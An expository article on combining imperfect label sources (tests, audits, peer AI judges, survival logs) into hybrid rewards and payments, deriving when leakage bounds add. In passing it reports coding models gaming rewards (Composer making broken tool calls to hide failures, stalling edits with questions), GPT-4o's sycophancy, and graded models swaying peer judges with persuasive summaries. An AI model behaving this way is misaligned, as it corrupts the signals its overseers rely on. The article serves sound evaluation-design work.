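# Hybrid labels from imperfect sources: when error bounds add and when independence is needed

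## What is a hybrid label, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Machine-learning models learn from labels, which are verdicts such as "correct" or "0.7 out of 1" that steer training toward some outputs and away from others. People use similar labels to decide whether an AI agent, or the company that runs it, gets paid for a job. A program can compute the label exactly in chess or arithmetic, but no such program exists for most work that people want done. Developers instead build a hybrid label by combining several sources, each of which covers part of the question. Every source makes mistakes, and a designer who wants to know how far to trust the label would like to measure each source's mistakes and add them up.

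### Four ways to grade a code change

Suppose a coding model submits changes to a software project. Hidden tests, which the model cannot read, check how the changed code behaves when run. A human engineer audits a random sample of the changes. A second AI model, the peer, reads each change and reports on it. A log records whether the change is still in use after, say, sixty days. This set-up resembles, on a smaller scale, an example in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), where a client hires a provider to migrate a production system and bases the payment on evidence such as hidden tests, later audits and judgments drawn from other providers' reports.

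Hidden tests have the clearest meaning of the four, but they cover only behaviour, and only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied what such tests miss in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code and some did not fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the fraction will not carry over to current models.

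Some defects don't affect a program's current behaviour, so no test of that behaviour can detect them. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. A task asked for every warning message to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output is currently the same as if every line went through the function. But if someone changes where the function writes, only the first line of each warning will go to the new destination.

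Tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, are broken. Some of its tests require implementation details that aren't in the instructions, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

Human auditors can judge readability and fit, but audits take so many hours that only a few cases can be audited. Auditors are also inconsistent. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without saying where they came from, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. Reviewers who know who wrote a change also respond to more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, cites a finding by Tsay and colleagues that, across 659,501 proposed changes, an author's history with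 a project and ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did.

The peer model is cheap enough to run on everything and needs no ground truth, but it may share the author's blind spots or be swayed by persuasive text. Della Penna cites research in which language models acting as judges favoured their own outputs.

Whether a change survives in use is evidence from outside the grading process, and it is separate from whether the change was accepted. *Merged, Not Measured* cites work on 1,210 accepted bug fixes, which found that acceptance was a poor guide to later code quality. But evidence from survival comes late and exists only for accepted changes, and bad code also survives where nobody looks at it.

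Della Penna sorts label sources by their advantages and their characteristic risks. The coding example fits into that scheme as follows.

| Source | Della Penna's category | Advantage | Characteristic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Direct verification | Clear meaning | Only some outcomes are observable; the graded party may affect which ones occur |
| Spot audit | Proxy or holdout | Stands in for an outcome that nobody can observe directly | The proxy drifts from the real goal, or cases change |
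| Peer model's report | Peer or later report | Works without direct verification | Collusion, common errors, manipulation of the peer |
| Survival in use | Direct verification | A realised outcome | As for hidden tests |
| All four together | Hybrid settlement | Can add independent information; a fallback if one source fails | Hidden double counting, correlated parts, complex provenance |

Designers combine sources because each source has different gaps. An auditor can spot half-converted warnings in changes that pass every test, and the tests run on the thousands of changes that the auditor never opens. The last row of the table lists the drawback of combining sources.

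### From components to a label

Each source supplies one component of the label. C1 comes from the hidden tests, C2 from the audit, C3 from the peer's report and C4 from survival. Each component equals 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise, and changes that the auditor never opens get C2 = 1 by default. A combining rule h, fixed before grading starts, turns the components into the hybrid label Y = h(C1, C2, C3, C4). The strictest rule labels a change good only if all four components equal 1. Other rules require only one pass, or take a majority or a weighted average.

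Real systems mix these rules. In FrontierCode, a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a hard stop, such as correctness or staying within the scope of the task. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of all the criteria it meets, including an AI reviewer's opinion of the code. Intercom, a customer-service company that charges by outcome for its chatbot Fin, uses an any-may-pass rule. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for further help.

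The graded party is the one whose output the label scores, here the coding model. Its change is supposed to affect the label, but the label can go wrong if the model also influences how evidence is turned into a verdict, for example by editing a test file or writing the summary from which the peer judges the change. Della Penna therefore distinguishes two labels. The reference label, Y°, is what an agreed procedure would give if the graded party's output had no direct influence on the label, with the adopted change and the outside evidence held fixed. The operational label, Y, is what the deployed pipeline produces. The reference label can still be wrong, because it also passes incomplete fixes if the agreed tests check too little.

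Both labels involve chance, so we compare them by their probabilities. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. For two coins, this is the difference between their probabilities of heads, because their probabilities of tails differ by the same amount and no other event differs by more. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.53, the total variation is 0.03.

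Leakage, written ε, is the total variation between the operational label and the reference label when the scenario is fixed, including what the participants knew, what they submitted and what the institution decided. If the agreed procedure would pass a change with probability 0.50 and the pipeline passes it with probability 0.53, the leakage is 0.03. The same definition applies to a single component and its reference version. Total variation measures how much the rates differ, not whether the labels agree in each case. For example, two fair coins tossed separately have a total variation of zero but disagree on about half the tosses.

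### Four faults

Random error has no consistent direction. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes that had originally been accepted, and part of that is random error, though some of it may reflect standards that had changed since the original decisions. More data helps reduce the effect of random error. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, trains its model Composer on real users' responses, a signal they call noisy enough to need large batches before progress shows.

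A fixed bias shifts labels in the same direction whatever the person or model being graded does, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. For example, an overly strict test fails the same correct solution every time it runs.

When the graded party can influence the label, the error differs from the other kinds because it depends on that party's behaviour. Cursor's pipeline at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor then started scoring broken calls as failures.

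A small example of Della Penna's suggests that bias can reward misreporting more than manipulation does, even though nobody tampers with the label. An adviser earns 1 for calling a label correctly and 0 for a miss. The reference label is a fair coin, and the payment scheme treats the honest report, "fifty-fifty", as a call of tails. If the adviser can push the heads rate to 0.53 by calling heads, doing so earns 0.53 on average, against 0.50 for honesty. Now suppose the heads rate is 0.53 whatever anybody reports. Honesty then earns 0.47 and calling heads earns 0.53, so the gain from misreporting doubles from 0.03 to 0.06. Della Penna's definition of leakage therefore includes both bias and manipulation.

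The combining rule can also give the wrong label when every component is right. Intercom's log may correctly record that a customer left without asking for more help, but some customers leave because they have given up, and the rule labels those conversations resolved. In the coding example, an any-may-pass rule would accept a change that passed the tests even if the auditor had correctly found that it broke another feature. Composer's reward function had a similar fault. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Nothing in the reward function reversed that incentive. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the function.

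Leakage reflects only some of these faults. It reflects influence by the graded party, and also bias, unless the agreed procedure has the same bias. It does not reflect a faulty rule if the reference label uses the same rule, and it may or may not reflect random error. Suppose a pipeline flips one label in ten at random. If the reference procedure would pass a change with probability 0.80, the pipeline passes it with probability 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the leakage is 0.06. If the reference probability is 0.50, the pipeline's probability is also 0.50, so the leakage is zero even though a tenth of the labels are wrong. A low ε therefore indicates fidelity to the agreed procedure, and a designer who wants accuracy has to measure it separately.

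### Components that move together

Two thermometers in the same room rise and fall together because they measure the same temperature, although neither affects the other. When the room temperature is held fixed, the readings vary only through each instrument's own error, and knowing that one reads half a degree high doesn't help predict the other's error. The readings are conditionally independent given the room temperature. If both thermometers hang above one radiator, however, they will read high together even at a fixed room temperature, so the state of the radiator has to be held fixed too. A claim of conditional independence therefore needs to specify which facts are held fixed.

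Hidden tests and a peer model likewise agree much of the time because they assess the same change. For the hybrid label, it matters whether their verdicts are still correlated when the change is held constant. They will be if the peer can read the test results, or if a single model misread the specification and wrote both the tests and the review from that misreading. Della Penna warns that "module names do not establish independence" because separate prompts to one model can share biases, retrieved documents or contaminated training data.

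### Rewards, payments and the sum of the parts

A hybrid label may serve as a training label, which sets a reward, or as a settlement label, which decides a payment. Composer's rewards are training labels, and Cursor can turn user responses into an updated model as often as every five hours. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft standard for commerce between AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, which uses settlement labels. The client's money stays in escrow until an evaluator marks the submitted job complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. The evaluator may be a program that aggregates several outside signals, in which case its verdict is a hybrid label.

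The same arithmetic applies to rewards and payments, because each assigns a number to every possible label. Della Penna shows that if those numbers lie between a and b, the expected amount changes by at most (b − a) times the total variation between the labels. With a leakage of 0.03, a reward between 0 and 1 shifts by at most 0.03 on average, and a fee of either $0 or $200 shifts by at most $6. This result requires bounded numbers, so it does not cover some standard scoring formulas, such as the plain logarithmic score. It also applies to only one episode at a time. Training repeats the same small error over many updates, so a small shift in each reward does not guarantee a small shift in the resulting behaviour.

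Checking parts separately is already common practice. OpenAI tests many adjustments to its models independently and then combines them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this failed in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The weighting was not the only problem, since user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so one component was itself biased. OpenAI's tests of the combined model also missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it.

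Suppose a team examines the four components of the label in the coding example separately and finds leakages of at most 0.01 for the hidden tests, 0.02 for the audit, 0.03 for the peer's report and 0.01 for survival. Della Penna proves that the hybrid label leaks at most the sum of these bounds, 0.07, if the components are conditionally independent, and gives a counterexample showing that the sum can fail as a bound if they are not.

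## When do the error bounds of the parts add up?

Bounds on how often each component is wrong, counted case by case, always add, even if the components share a model, a data source or an author. Bounds on leakage, which compares probabilities instead of cases, can fail to add unless a further condition holds. Della Penna's condition, conditional independence, is sufficient, but many realistic hybrid labels don't meet it. Leakages also add under two weaker conditions.

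### Counting mistakes case by case

Suppose each component has a correct value on each case. For the hidden tests in the coding example, the correct value might be the verdict that a complete and fair set of tests would give on the same change. A component's realised error, e, is the probability that its actual value differs from its correct value on the same case. Suppose the realised errors are 0.02 for the hidden tests, 0.01 for the audit, 0.05 for the peer's report and 0.03 for survival in use.

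The combining rule h always gives the same output for the same inputs. The hybrid label can therefore differ from the label that correct components would have produced only if at least one component is wrong. Out of 1,000 changes, the tests are wrong on about 20, the audit on 10, the peer on 50 and the survival record on 30. These four lists have 110 entries between them, so they can't name more than 110 different changes, and the label differs on at most 11% of cases. In general:

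P(label differs from h of the correct components) ≤ e1 + e2 + … + eK

Mathematicians call this the union bound. It holds however the errors are related, because dependence affects only how much the lists overlap. Only 50 changes have any error if the three shorter lists lie inside the peer's list, while about 106 do if the errors are independent. Proving independence would therefore help the designer very little here. *Chernoff-Hoeffding Inequality and Applications* (2012) gives a similar comparison for a total failure probability of 1%. Under the union bound, each of t parts can fail with probability 0.01/t, and independence raises that limit only to about 0.01005/t.

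The bound also helps with planning. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes an "error budget", which divides the allowed probability of failure among the things that could go wrong. A team that can tolerate 5% wrong labels might allow the peer 2% and each of the other components 1%.

*A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) uses the same principle to verify programs. The failure probabilities of successive steps add, even when later inputs depend on earlier outputs. Hybrid labels often have this structure, for example when the peer reads the test results before reporting. In AI alignment, *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing among several candidate answers to a prompt. The same annotators may rate all the candidates, which can make the errors in the estimated scores correlated. The guarantee still covers every candidate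 at once because it uses a union bound.

Correct components can still produce a wrong label if the rule that combines them is faulty, so the error bound needs a separate term for the rule. If the rule would give the wrong verdict on 4% of changes even with all four components correct, the label is wrong on at most 11% + 4% = 15% of changes.

The definition of "correct value" determines which term an error counts toward. In the coding example, a change the auditor never opens gets C2 = 1 by default. Suppose the auditor opens one change in ten, at random, and a careful audit would reject 30% of all changes. If the correct value of C2 is the verdict of a careful audit, the default is wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of changes, so e2 is at least 0.27. A designer could instead define the default as the correct value for unopened changes. Then e2 may be tiny, but the rule's error includes every bad change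 that gets through because nobody audited it. Both definitions give a valid bound, as long as the designer uses the same one for both terms.

To estimate e, someone has to establish the correct value for a sample of cases and compare it with what the component reported for each one. Comparing overall rates is not enough. If a peer passes 80% of changes and 80% deserve to pass, the peer may still be wrong on up to 40% of them, because it could pass all the bad changes and reject an equal number of good ones.

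This comparison isn't available for some components. A language model that reads the same change twice may give two different reports, and usually nobody has run the reference version. The designer can then only compare how probable each verdict is under the two procedures, which is what leakage measures.

### Adding leakages

Lemma 2 of *Beyond Self-Resolution* gives conditions under which leakages add. Let Y = h(C1, …, CK) be the operational label and Y° = h(C1°, …, CK°) the reference label, which the same rule h computes from the reference versions of the components. Each component may have a different leakage bound, ε1 to εK, and each bound must hold in every scenario.

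The lemma requires the operational components to be mutually independent given a scenario that fixes what all the participants knew, what they submitted and what the institution decided. It requires the reference components to be mutually independent given a scenario that fixes what the participants knew, the official record of everyone's submissions except the graded party's, and the decision. Mutual independence means that knowing all the other components gives no further information about the remaining one. Under these conditions, Y leaks at most ε1 + … + εK relative to Y°.

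Della Penna proves this by starting with four reference components and replacing them one at a time with their operational versions, first C1° with C1, then C2° with C2, and so on through all four. Nobody has to build the mixed pipelines in between, because they are probability distributions obtained by multiplying the distributions of the separate components. Independence allows the proof to begin and end with the real pipelines.

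Each swap changes the joint distribution of the components only by the total variation distance between the old and new versions of the swapped component. The other three components have the same distribution before and after the swap, so we can draw their values once and use them on both sides, leaving only the swapped component to differ. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the first and last joint distributions is at most the sum of the distances for the individual swaps.

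Applying h to the components to get the label cannot increase the total variation, which is the largest difference in probability over all events. Any event involving the label, such as "the change passes", is also an event involving the components, because it occurs exactly when they take one of the combinations that h turns into a pass. The largest difference for the label therefore cannot exceed the largest difference for the components. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, gives a version that also covers random rules, so h may break ties at random.

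Now suppose 0.02, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03 are leakages instead of realised errors. The total distance is at most 0.02 after the first swap, 0.03 after the second, 0.08 after the third and 0.11 after the fourth, so the label's leakage is at most 0.11.

A slightly sharper bound is available. For two independent components with leakages a and b, Kontorovich gives the bound a + b − ab. Applying it repeatedly gives the product form:

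1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.106

A designer who knows only the four leakages can't improve on this bound. Suppose the reference procedure always passes a change on all four components, while the operational components fail it independently with probabilities 0.02, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03. If all four must pass, the reference label always passes the change and the operational label passes it with probability 0.894. The leakage is therefore 0.106, exactly the value the product form gives.

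The true figure can be much lower if the reference verdicts are uncertain. Kontorovich considers components whose two pass probabilities lie symmetrically around one half, such as 0.49 under one procedure and 0.51 under the other. Their combined leakage is at most the square root of the sum of their squared leakages, which is 0.062 here. A few extra failures are much harder to detect when the verdicts are nearly coin tosses than when they would otherwise always be passes.

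We can't tell from the separate leakages which of these situations applies. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that uses the full distribution of each component to estimate the joint leakage to within a constant factor. Calculating the joint leakage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. With only four yes-or-no components, though, a computer can calculate it exactly by going through all sixteen combinations.

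### What a leaky label costs

Della Penna also works out how leakage weakens the incentive to report honestly. The honest margin is how much more an honest report earns on average than the best misreport when the reference label decides the payment. The label sensitivity L is the most that the expected payment can change per unit of total variation (at most b − a for payments between a and b, as before).

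By Theorem 1, switching from the reference label to an operational label with leakage ε reduces the honest margin by at most 2Lε, so honest reporting is still the best strategy if the margin under the reference label exceeds 2Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.11, this guarantee requires a margin above 0.22. If the payment is a fee of either $0 or $200, the expected fee under the reference label must be over $44 higher for honest reporting than for any alternative.

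The factor of two appears because leakage can lower the expected payment for an honest report by Lε and raise the expected payment for a misreport by the same amount. Proposition 5 shows that both can happen at once, so no smaller factor would be safe. Both happen in the earlier example of the adviser calling the biased coin, where, with a leakage of 0.11, calling heads earns 0.22 more than reporting honestly. A flat bonus of 0.20 for the honest report would still leave the adviser 0.02 better off calling heads.

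This is a worst case, and some payment schemes do better. The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the square of its difference from the outcome. Della Penna calculates that an adviser who can push the heads rate from 0.50 to 0.50 + ε, and who forecasts the new rate, gains only ε² under this score, or about 0.012 for ε = 0.11.

Raising the payments doesn't fix an honest margin that is too small, because doubling every payment doubles both the margin and L. Larger payments do help when the adviser has an outside interest in the decision, for example as a vendor who wants the contract. If that interest is worth at most D, honesty requires a margin above D + 2Lε, and D doesn't grow with the payments unless the contract does too.

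All these thresholds use the hybrid label's leakage. If the components aren't independent, the designer may have based the 0.22 margin on a leakage bound that doesn't hold.

### Why only one of the sums needs independence

The two sums look alike, and the proof of one can use the other. They are connected by a second definition of total variation, which *Discontinuous transition in 2D Potts* (2026) gives beside the usual one in an appendix. Under this definition, the total variation between two distributions is the smallest probability of disagreement over all ways of pairing them, that is, of generating a value from each in a single experiment.

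The earlier pair of coins, with heads probabilities of 0.50 and 0.53, disagree half the time when tossed separately. But a computer can generate both results from a single random number between 0 and 1, calling the first coin heads if the number is below 0.50 and the second heads if it is below 0.53. The coins then disagree only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.53, which happens 3% of the time, the lowest rate possible for these two probabilities.

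*Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018) derives the sum-of-leakages bound by pairing each operational component with its reference in the best possible way, so that the pair disagrees with probability equal to the leakage. It generates the pairs independently of one another. The full set of operational values can differ from the full set of reference values only if some pair disagrees, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most the sum of the leakages. The same construction gives the product form, because the probability that every pair agrees is the product of the separate probabilities of agreement.

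The argument requires independence because it generates the pairs separately. The four operational values must have the same joint distribution as in the real pipeline, and so must the reference values. Separate generation achieves this only if the real components are independent.

If the components are dependent, their best pairings may not all be able to hold at once. Suppose each component has the same pass rate as its reference, so the two always agree under their best pairing. The joint distributions can still differ, for instance if two components fail together in the operational pipeline but separately under the reference procedure. The best pairings then cannot all hold at once, because every operational component would equal its reference in every draw and the joint distributions would be identical. At least one pair must therefore sometimes disagree, even though every leakage is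 zero.

Realised errors avoid this difficulty because each case already has an actual value and a correct value for every component, so nobody has to construct a pairing.

Sometimes a team can run the reference procedure alongside the operational one, for example by repeating the hidden tests on a clean machine that the graded model has never touched. If it can do this for every component on the same cases, it can count how often each component disagrees with its reference. By the union bound, the sum of these disagreement rates is an upper bound on the label's leakage in the scenario the cases come from, whether or not the components are independent. The sum can overstate leakage because it includes chance disagreements. A peer model that answers at random will often disagree with a second run of itself, even if its leakage is zero.

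### When the parts track the same unknown fact

Lemma 2 holds fixed what the participants knew, but they usually don't know for certain whether a change is correct. Whether it passes hidden tests and whether it survives in use both depend on its correctness. Suppose that, given everything the participants knew, submitted and decided, the change is correct with probability 0.8. A correct change passes the tests with probability 0.95 and survives with probability 0.90. For an incorrect change, these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.40. Suppose also that the two results are independent once we know whether the change is correct.

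Overall, the change passes the tests with probability 0.82 and survives with probability 0.80. If the two results were independent given the scenario, both would happen with probability 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.656. The actual probability is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.708. If the change passes the tests, its probability of survival rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

Lemma 2 as stated therefore does not cover this label, even if nobody has manipulated anything. The example is fairly typical, because designers include components for the new information they give the participants, and two components that give new information about the same fact will usually be correlated. The lemma fits better when the components concern unrelated facts, or when the only uncertainty left is separate random noise in each one. When the lemma doesn't apply, the sum may still be correct, but the designer needs another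 argument for it.

#### Holding the truth fixed

One such argument also holds the truth fixed, bounding each component's leakage separately for correct and incorrect changes. Della Penna doesn't state this version, but it follows from Lemma 2 and a standard property of total variation. If the operational components are independent once both the scenario and the truth are fixed, and the reference components are too, Lemma 2 applies within each group of changes. The probability of any event is a weighted average of its probabilities in the two groups, so the overall difference between the two labels can't exceed the weighted average of the differences within the groups.

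The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

| Component | Leakage if the change is correct (probability 0.8) | Leakage if it is incorrect (probability 0.2) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Spot audit | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Peer's report | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Survival in use | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.065 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The label again leaks at most 0.11, although the components are correlated given the scenario alone. But an ordinary check of each component would not measure the leakages in the last column. Suppose persuasive summaries make the peer pass incorrect changes 20 percentage points more often than it should, while excessive caution makes it pass correct changes 5 points less often. Its overall pass rate changes by 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0, so an ordinary check would show no leakage. The bound must instead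 use the weighted average of the two shifts, ignoring sign, which is 0.08. To measure this average, the team must know whether each change is correct in a sample from each group.

The averaging step also assumes that a change is equally likely to be correct in the operational and reference scenarios. This is natural when the change is the same in both. It can fail if the institution's decision used outside data, because the same decision may then be evidence of different things depending on what the graded party submitted. The bound must then include an extra term, the total variation distance between the two distributions of the truth. This follows from what *Independent finite approximations for Bayesian nonparametric inference* (2020) calls the propagation rule, by which passing two distributions through the same process can't move them further apart. If a change is correct with probability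 0.80 in one scenario and 0.82 in the other, the bound rises by 0.02.

Dividing changes only into correct and incorrect may be too coarse. Some incorrect changes visibly break the program, so they fail the tests and are soon removed. Others, like the half-converted warnings in FrontierCode, produce the right output for now, so they pass the tests and stay in use. Test results and survival are therefore still correlated among incorrect changes, and the designer also has to hold the type of defect fixed. Even holding a complete description of the change fixed may not be enough if two components share a mistake for another reason, such as a model's misreading of the specification that affected both the tests and the peer's review.

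#### Bounding each component given the earlier ones

Another approach is to put the components in some order and bound the leakage of C1 by itself, then the leakage of C2 among cases where C1 took a given value, then the leakage of C3 given the values of C1 and C2, and so on. These conditional leakages add whether or not the components are independent.

The proof resembles that of Lemma 2, except that each component depends on the ones before it. Suppose the operational pipeline produces the first few components and the reference procedure produces the rest, taking the earlier values as given. Moving the handover point one place later changes how a single component is produced. The components before it stay the same, and the same procedure produces those after it, so each move changes the result by at most the average conditional leakage of that component.

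Suppose the operational tests pass a change with probability 0.84 and the reference tests with probability 0.82, so the leakage is 0.02. After a pass, the change survives with probability 0.88 in the operational pipeline and 0.86 under the reference procedure. After a failure, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.51. The conditional leakage of survival is therefore 0.02 after a pass and 0.05 after a failure. Weighting these by how often the operational tests pass and fail gives 0.84 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.025. Any label that a fixed rule computes from these two components leaks at most 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.045.

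*Testing Graph Clusterability* (2018) contains this averaged bound for two components. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) uses the worst earlier value instead of the average, which makes the bound simpler to state but more pessimistic. In the example, it gives 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. In *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017), Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty prove a chain rule of the same kind for any number of components. They developed it because each part of a joint distribution can look perfectly uniform when the whole is far from uniform. Checking the parts separately misses this, but the conditional distances can't all be small if the joint distributions are far apart. In Della Penna's two-bit counterexample, for instance, each bit has zero leakage by itself, but the second bit's leakage given the first is 0.5.

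Estimating these bounds requires a lot of data. With four yes-or-no components, the last one needs a separate estimate for each of the eight combinations of earlier values. With ten, it needs 512, and many of those combinations will rarely occur. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one report can change the probability of each output, can supply them by design, without estimation.

Knowing which components affect which others also reduces the work of checking them. Daskalakis and Pan (2016), in *Square Hellinger Subadditivity for Bayesian Networks and its Applications to Identity Testing*, study distributions in which each variable depends directly on only a few earlier ones, called its parents. They note that the total variation between two such distributions with the same pattern of dependence is at most a sum of smaller terms, two for each variable: one for the variable and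 its parents together, and one for its parents alone. If the peer's report depends only on the test results, the team can check those two components jointly and doesn't have to examine every combination of all four. An unknown fact that affects every component undermines this shortcut unless the team can observe it and include it as a variable, because otherwise every component may carry information about every other.

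#### Payments that are weighted sums

The designer can add ordinary leakages without any of these conditions if the reward is a weighted average of component scores between 0 and 1. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are dependent, so the expected reward shifts by at most the weighted average of the leakages. With four equal weights and leakages of 0.02, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03, the shift is at most 0.0275, so the honest margin needs to exceed only 0.055 instead of 0.22.

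Adding the bounds works only if the reward is still a weighted average when it is paid. FrontierCode's hard requirements break this condition, because failing any one of them sets the score to zero. Paying a fee only when the average exceeds some threshold breaks it too. In both cases, the expected payment depends on how often particular combinations of results occur, and the separate leakages don't limit that.

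## How can parts that each pass an audit produce a label that fails?

A per-component audit compares each component with its reference version and ignores the others. In Remark 8, Della Penna shows that two components can each pass such an audit with zero leakage and still produce a label that depends entirely on what the graded party did. The example meets every condition of Lemma 2 except the independence of the operational components.

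### Two fair bits

Under the reference procedure, the components C1 and C2 are independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. In the deployed pipeline, C1 is still a fair toss, but C2 copies C1 if the graded party reports honestly and takes the opposite value if the graded party deviates. A peer model could behave this way if it sees the test result, then repeats it after reading an honest summary and contradicts it after reading a misleading one. The combining rule is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

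| C1, C2 | Reference procedure | Pipeline, honest report | Pipeline, deviation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who looks at C1 alone finds zeros and ones equally often whatever the graded party does, just as under the reference procedure. The same is true of C2, because copying or reversing a fair toss gives another fair toss. Both leakages are zero, so more data would not reveal a problem. But the label is always 0 after an honest report and always 1 after a deviation, so the total variation between the two labels is 1, the maximum.

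The reference label is a fair coin, because two independent tosses differ half the time. The operational label therefore leaks 1/2, whether or not the report is honest. The joint distribution of the two bits is also 1/2 away from the reference. For example, the bits match with probability 1/2 under the reference procedure but always match after an honest report.

The component audits also underestimate 2Lε, the bound on how much honest margin is lost to leakage. With payments between 0 and 1, L is 1. Adding the component leakages gives ε = 0, so the predicted loss is 0. The true leakage of 1/2 gives a bound of 1, and a scheme that pays 1 whenever the label is 1 reaches it. Under the reference label, honesty and deviation would each earn 0.5 on average, but in the pipeline honesty earns 0 and deviation earns 1. A designer who trusted the component audits would think any positive honest margin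 was enough, but the guarantee requires a margin above 1, which payments between 0 and 1 can't provide.

Exclusive-or is the worst case, but more familiar rules fail too. If both components must pass, the label passes with probability 0.25 under the reference procedure, 0.50 after an honest report and 0 after a deviation. If only one needs to pass, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.50 and 1. Both rules leak 0.25. A payment equal to the average of the two bits has an expected value of 0.5 in every case, so it is unaffected.

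An auditor can find the missing 1/2 by checking C2 separately in cases where C1 is 0 and where C1 is 1. In both groups, the reference version of C2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After an honest report, the operational C2 is always 0 in one group and always 1 in the other, so its leakage given C1 is 1/2. C1 has zero leakage, so the total is 1/2, which equals the true joint distance.

Counting disagreements with a reference run on the same cases would also work. Even if C1 always matches its reference, C2 disagrees with its own on half the cases, because C2's reference is a separate coin toss. The union bound is then 0 + 1/2.

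The auditor has to keep honest and deviating cases separate, whichever check it uses on the joint distribution. If the graded party deviates on a random half of the cases, all four combinations occur equally often in the pooled data, and even a joint check detects nothing. If it deviates on a tenth of them, the pooled distribution is 0.4 from the reference. Deviations aren't marked in real data, so the auditor may have to produce honest and deviating reports deliberately.

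### Why checking pairs and triples can fail too

Della Penna gives only the two-bit case, but a standard construction in probability extends it to any number of components. Suppose the four components of the coding example are independent fair coins under the reference procedure. In the pipeline, the first three are still independent fair coins, but the fourth takes the value that makes the number of ones even after an honest report and odd after a deviation.

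After either kind of report, the pipeline can produce only eight of the sixteen possible patterns, each with probability 1/8. If we ignore one component, the other three show all eight of their patterns equally often, because for each pattern exactly one value of the ignored component gives the required parity. Any two or three components therefore look like independent fair coins.

A team could check the four components singly, then all six pairs and all four triples, and all fourteen audits would pass. Only a check of all four together would show that half the patterns never occur, so the joint distribution is 1/2 away from the reference. With K components, every set of K − 1 passes, yet a label that records whether the number of ones is odd reveals the deviation with certainty. Checking the components in order finds nothing wrong until the last one, whose leakage given all the others is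 1/2.

Majority voting has the same weakness as grading by odd and even numbers, which nobody is likely to do. Suppose three judges each pass half of all answers and every pair of judges is independent. If the number of passes is always even, one of the four equally likely patterns has no passes and the other three have two, so the majority passes 75% of answers. If the number is always odd, three patterns have one pass and one has three, so the majority passes only 25%. A graded party that could switch the number of passes from always odd to always even would triple its pass rate without changing any judge's pass rate or any pair's rate of agreement. With five judges, any four of them independent, the majority passes 31% of answers if the number of passes is always even and 69% if it is always odd.

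An all-must-pass rule is less sensitive to parity. With four components, the label passes with probability 1/8 or 0, depending on the parity, instead of 1/16, so it leaks only 1/16.

According to the review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), the data needed for such checks grow exponentially with the number of variables that interact at once. The finished label has only two values, so checking it takes much less data.

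### Two judges and a cue

The failure can occur even with imperfect copying and an ordinary combining rule. Suppose two AI judges each pass half of all answers independently, so they agree 50% of the time. The graded model then starts opening every answer with a bold summary. On 60% of answers, both judges now base their verdicts on the summary, and they pass the same half of those answers and fail the rest. On the other 40%, they still judge independently. They now agree on 60% + 20% = 80% of answers, though each still passes half.

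| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass the answer | 25% | 40% |
| Only judge 1 passes it | 25% | 10% |
| Only judge 2 passes it | 25% | 10% |
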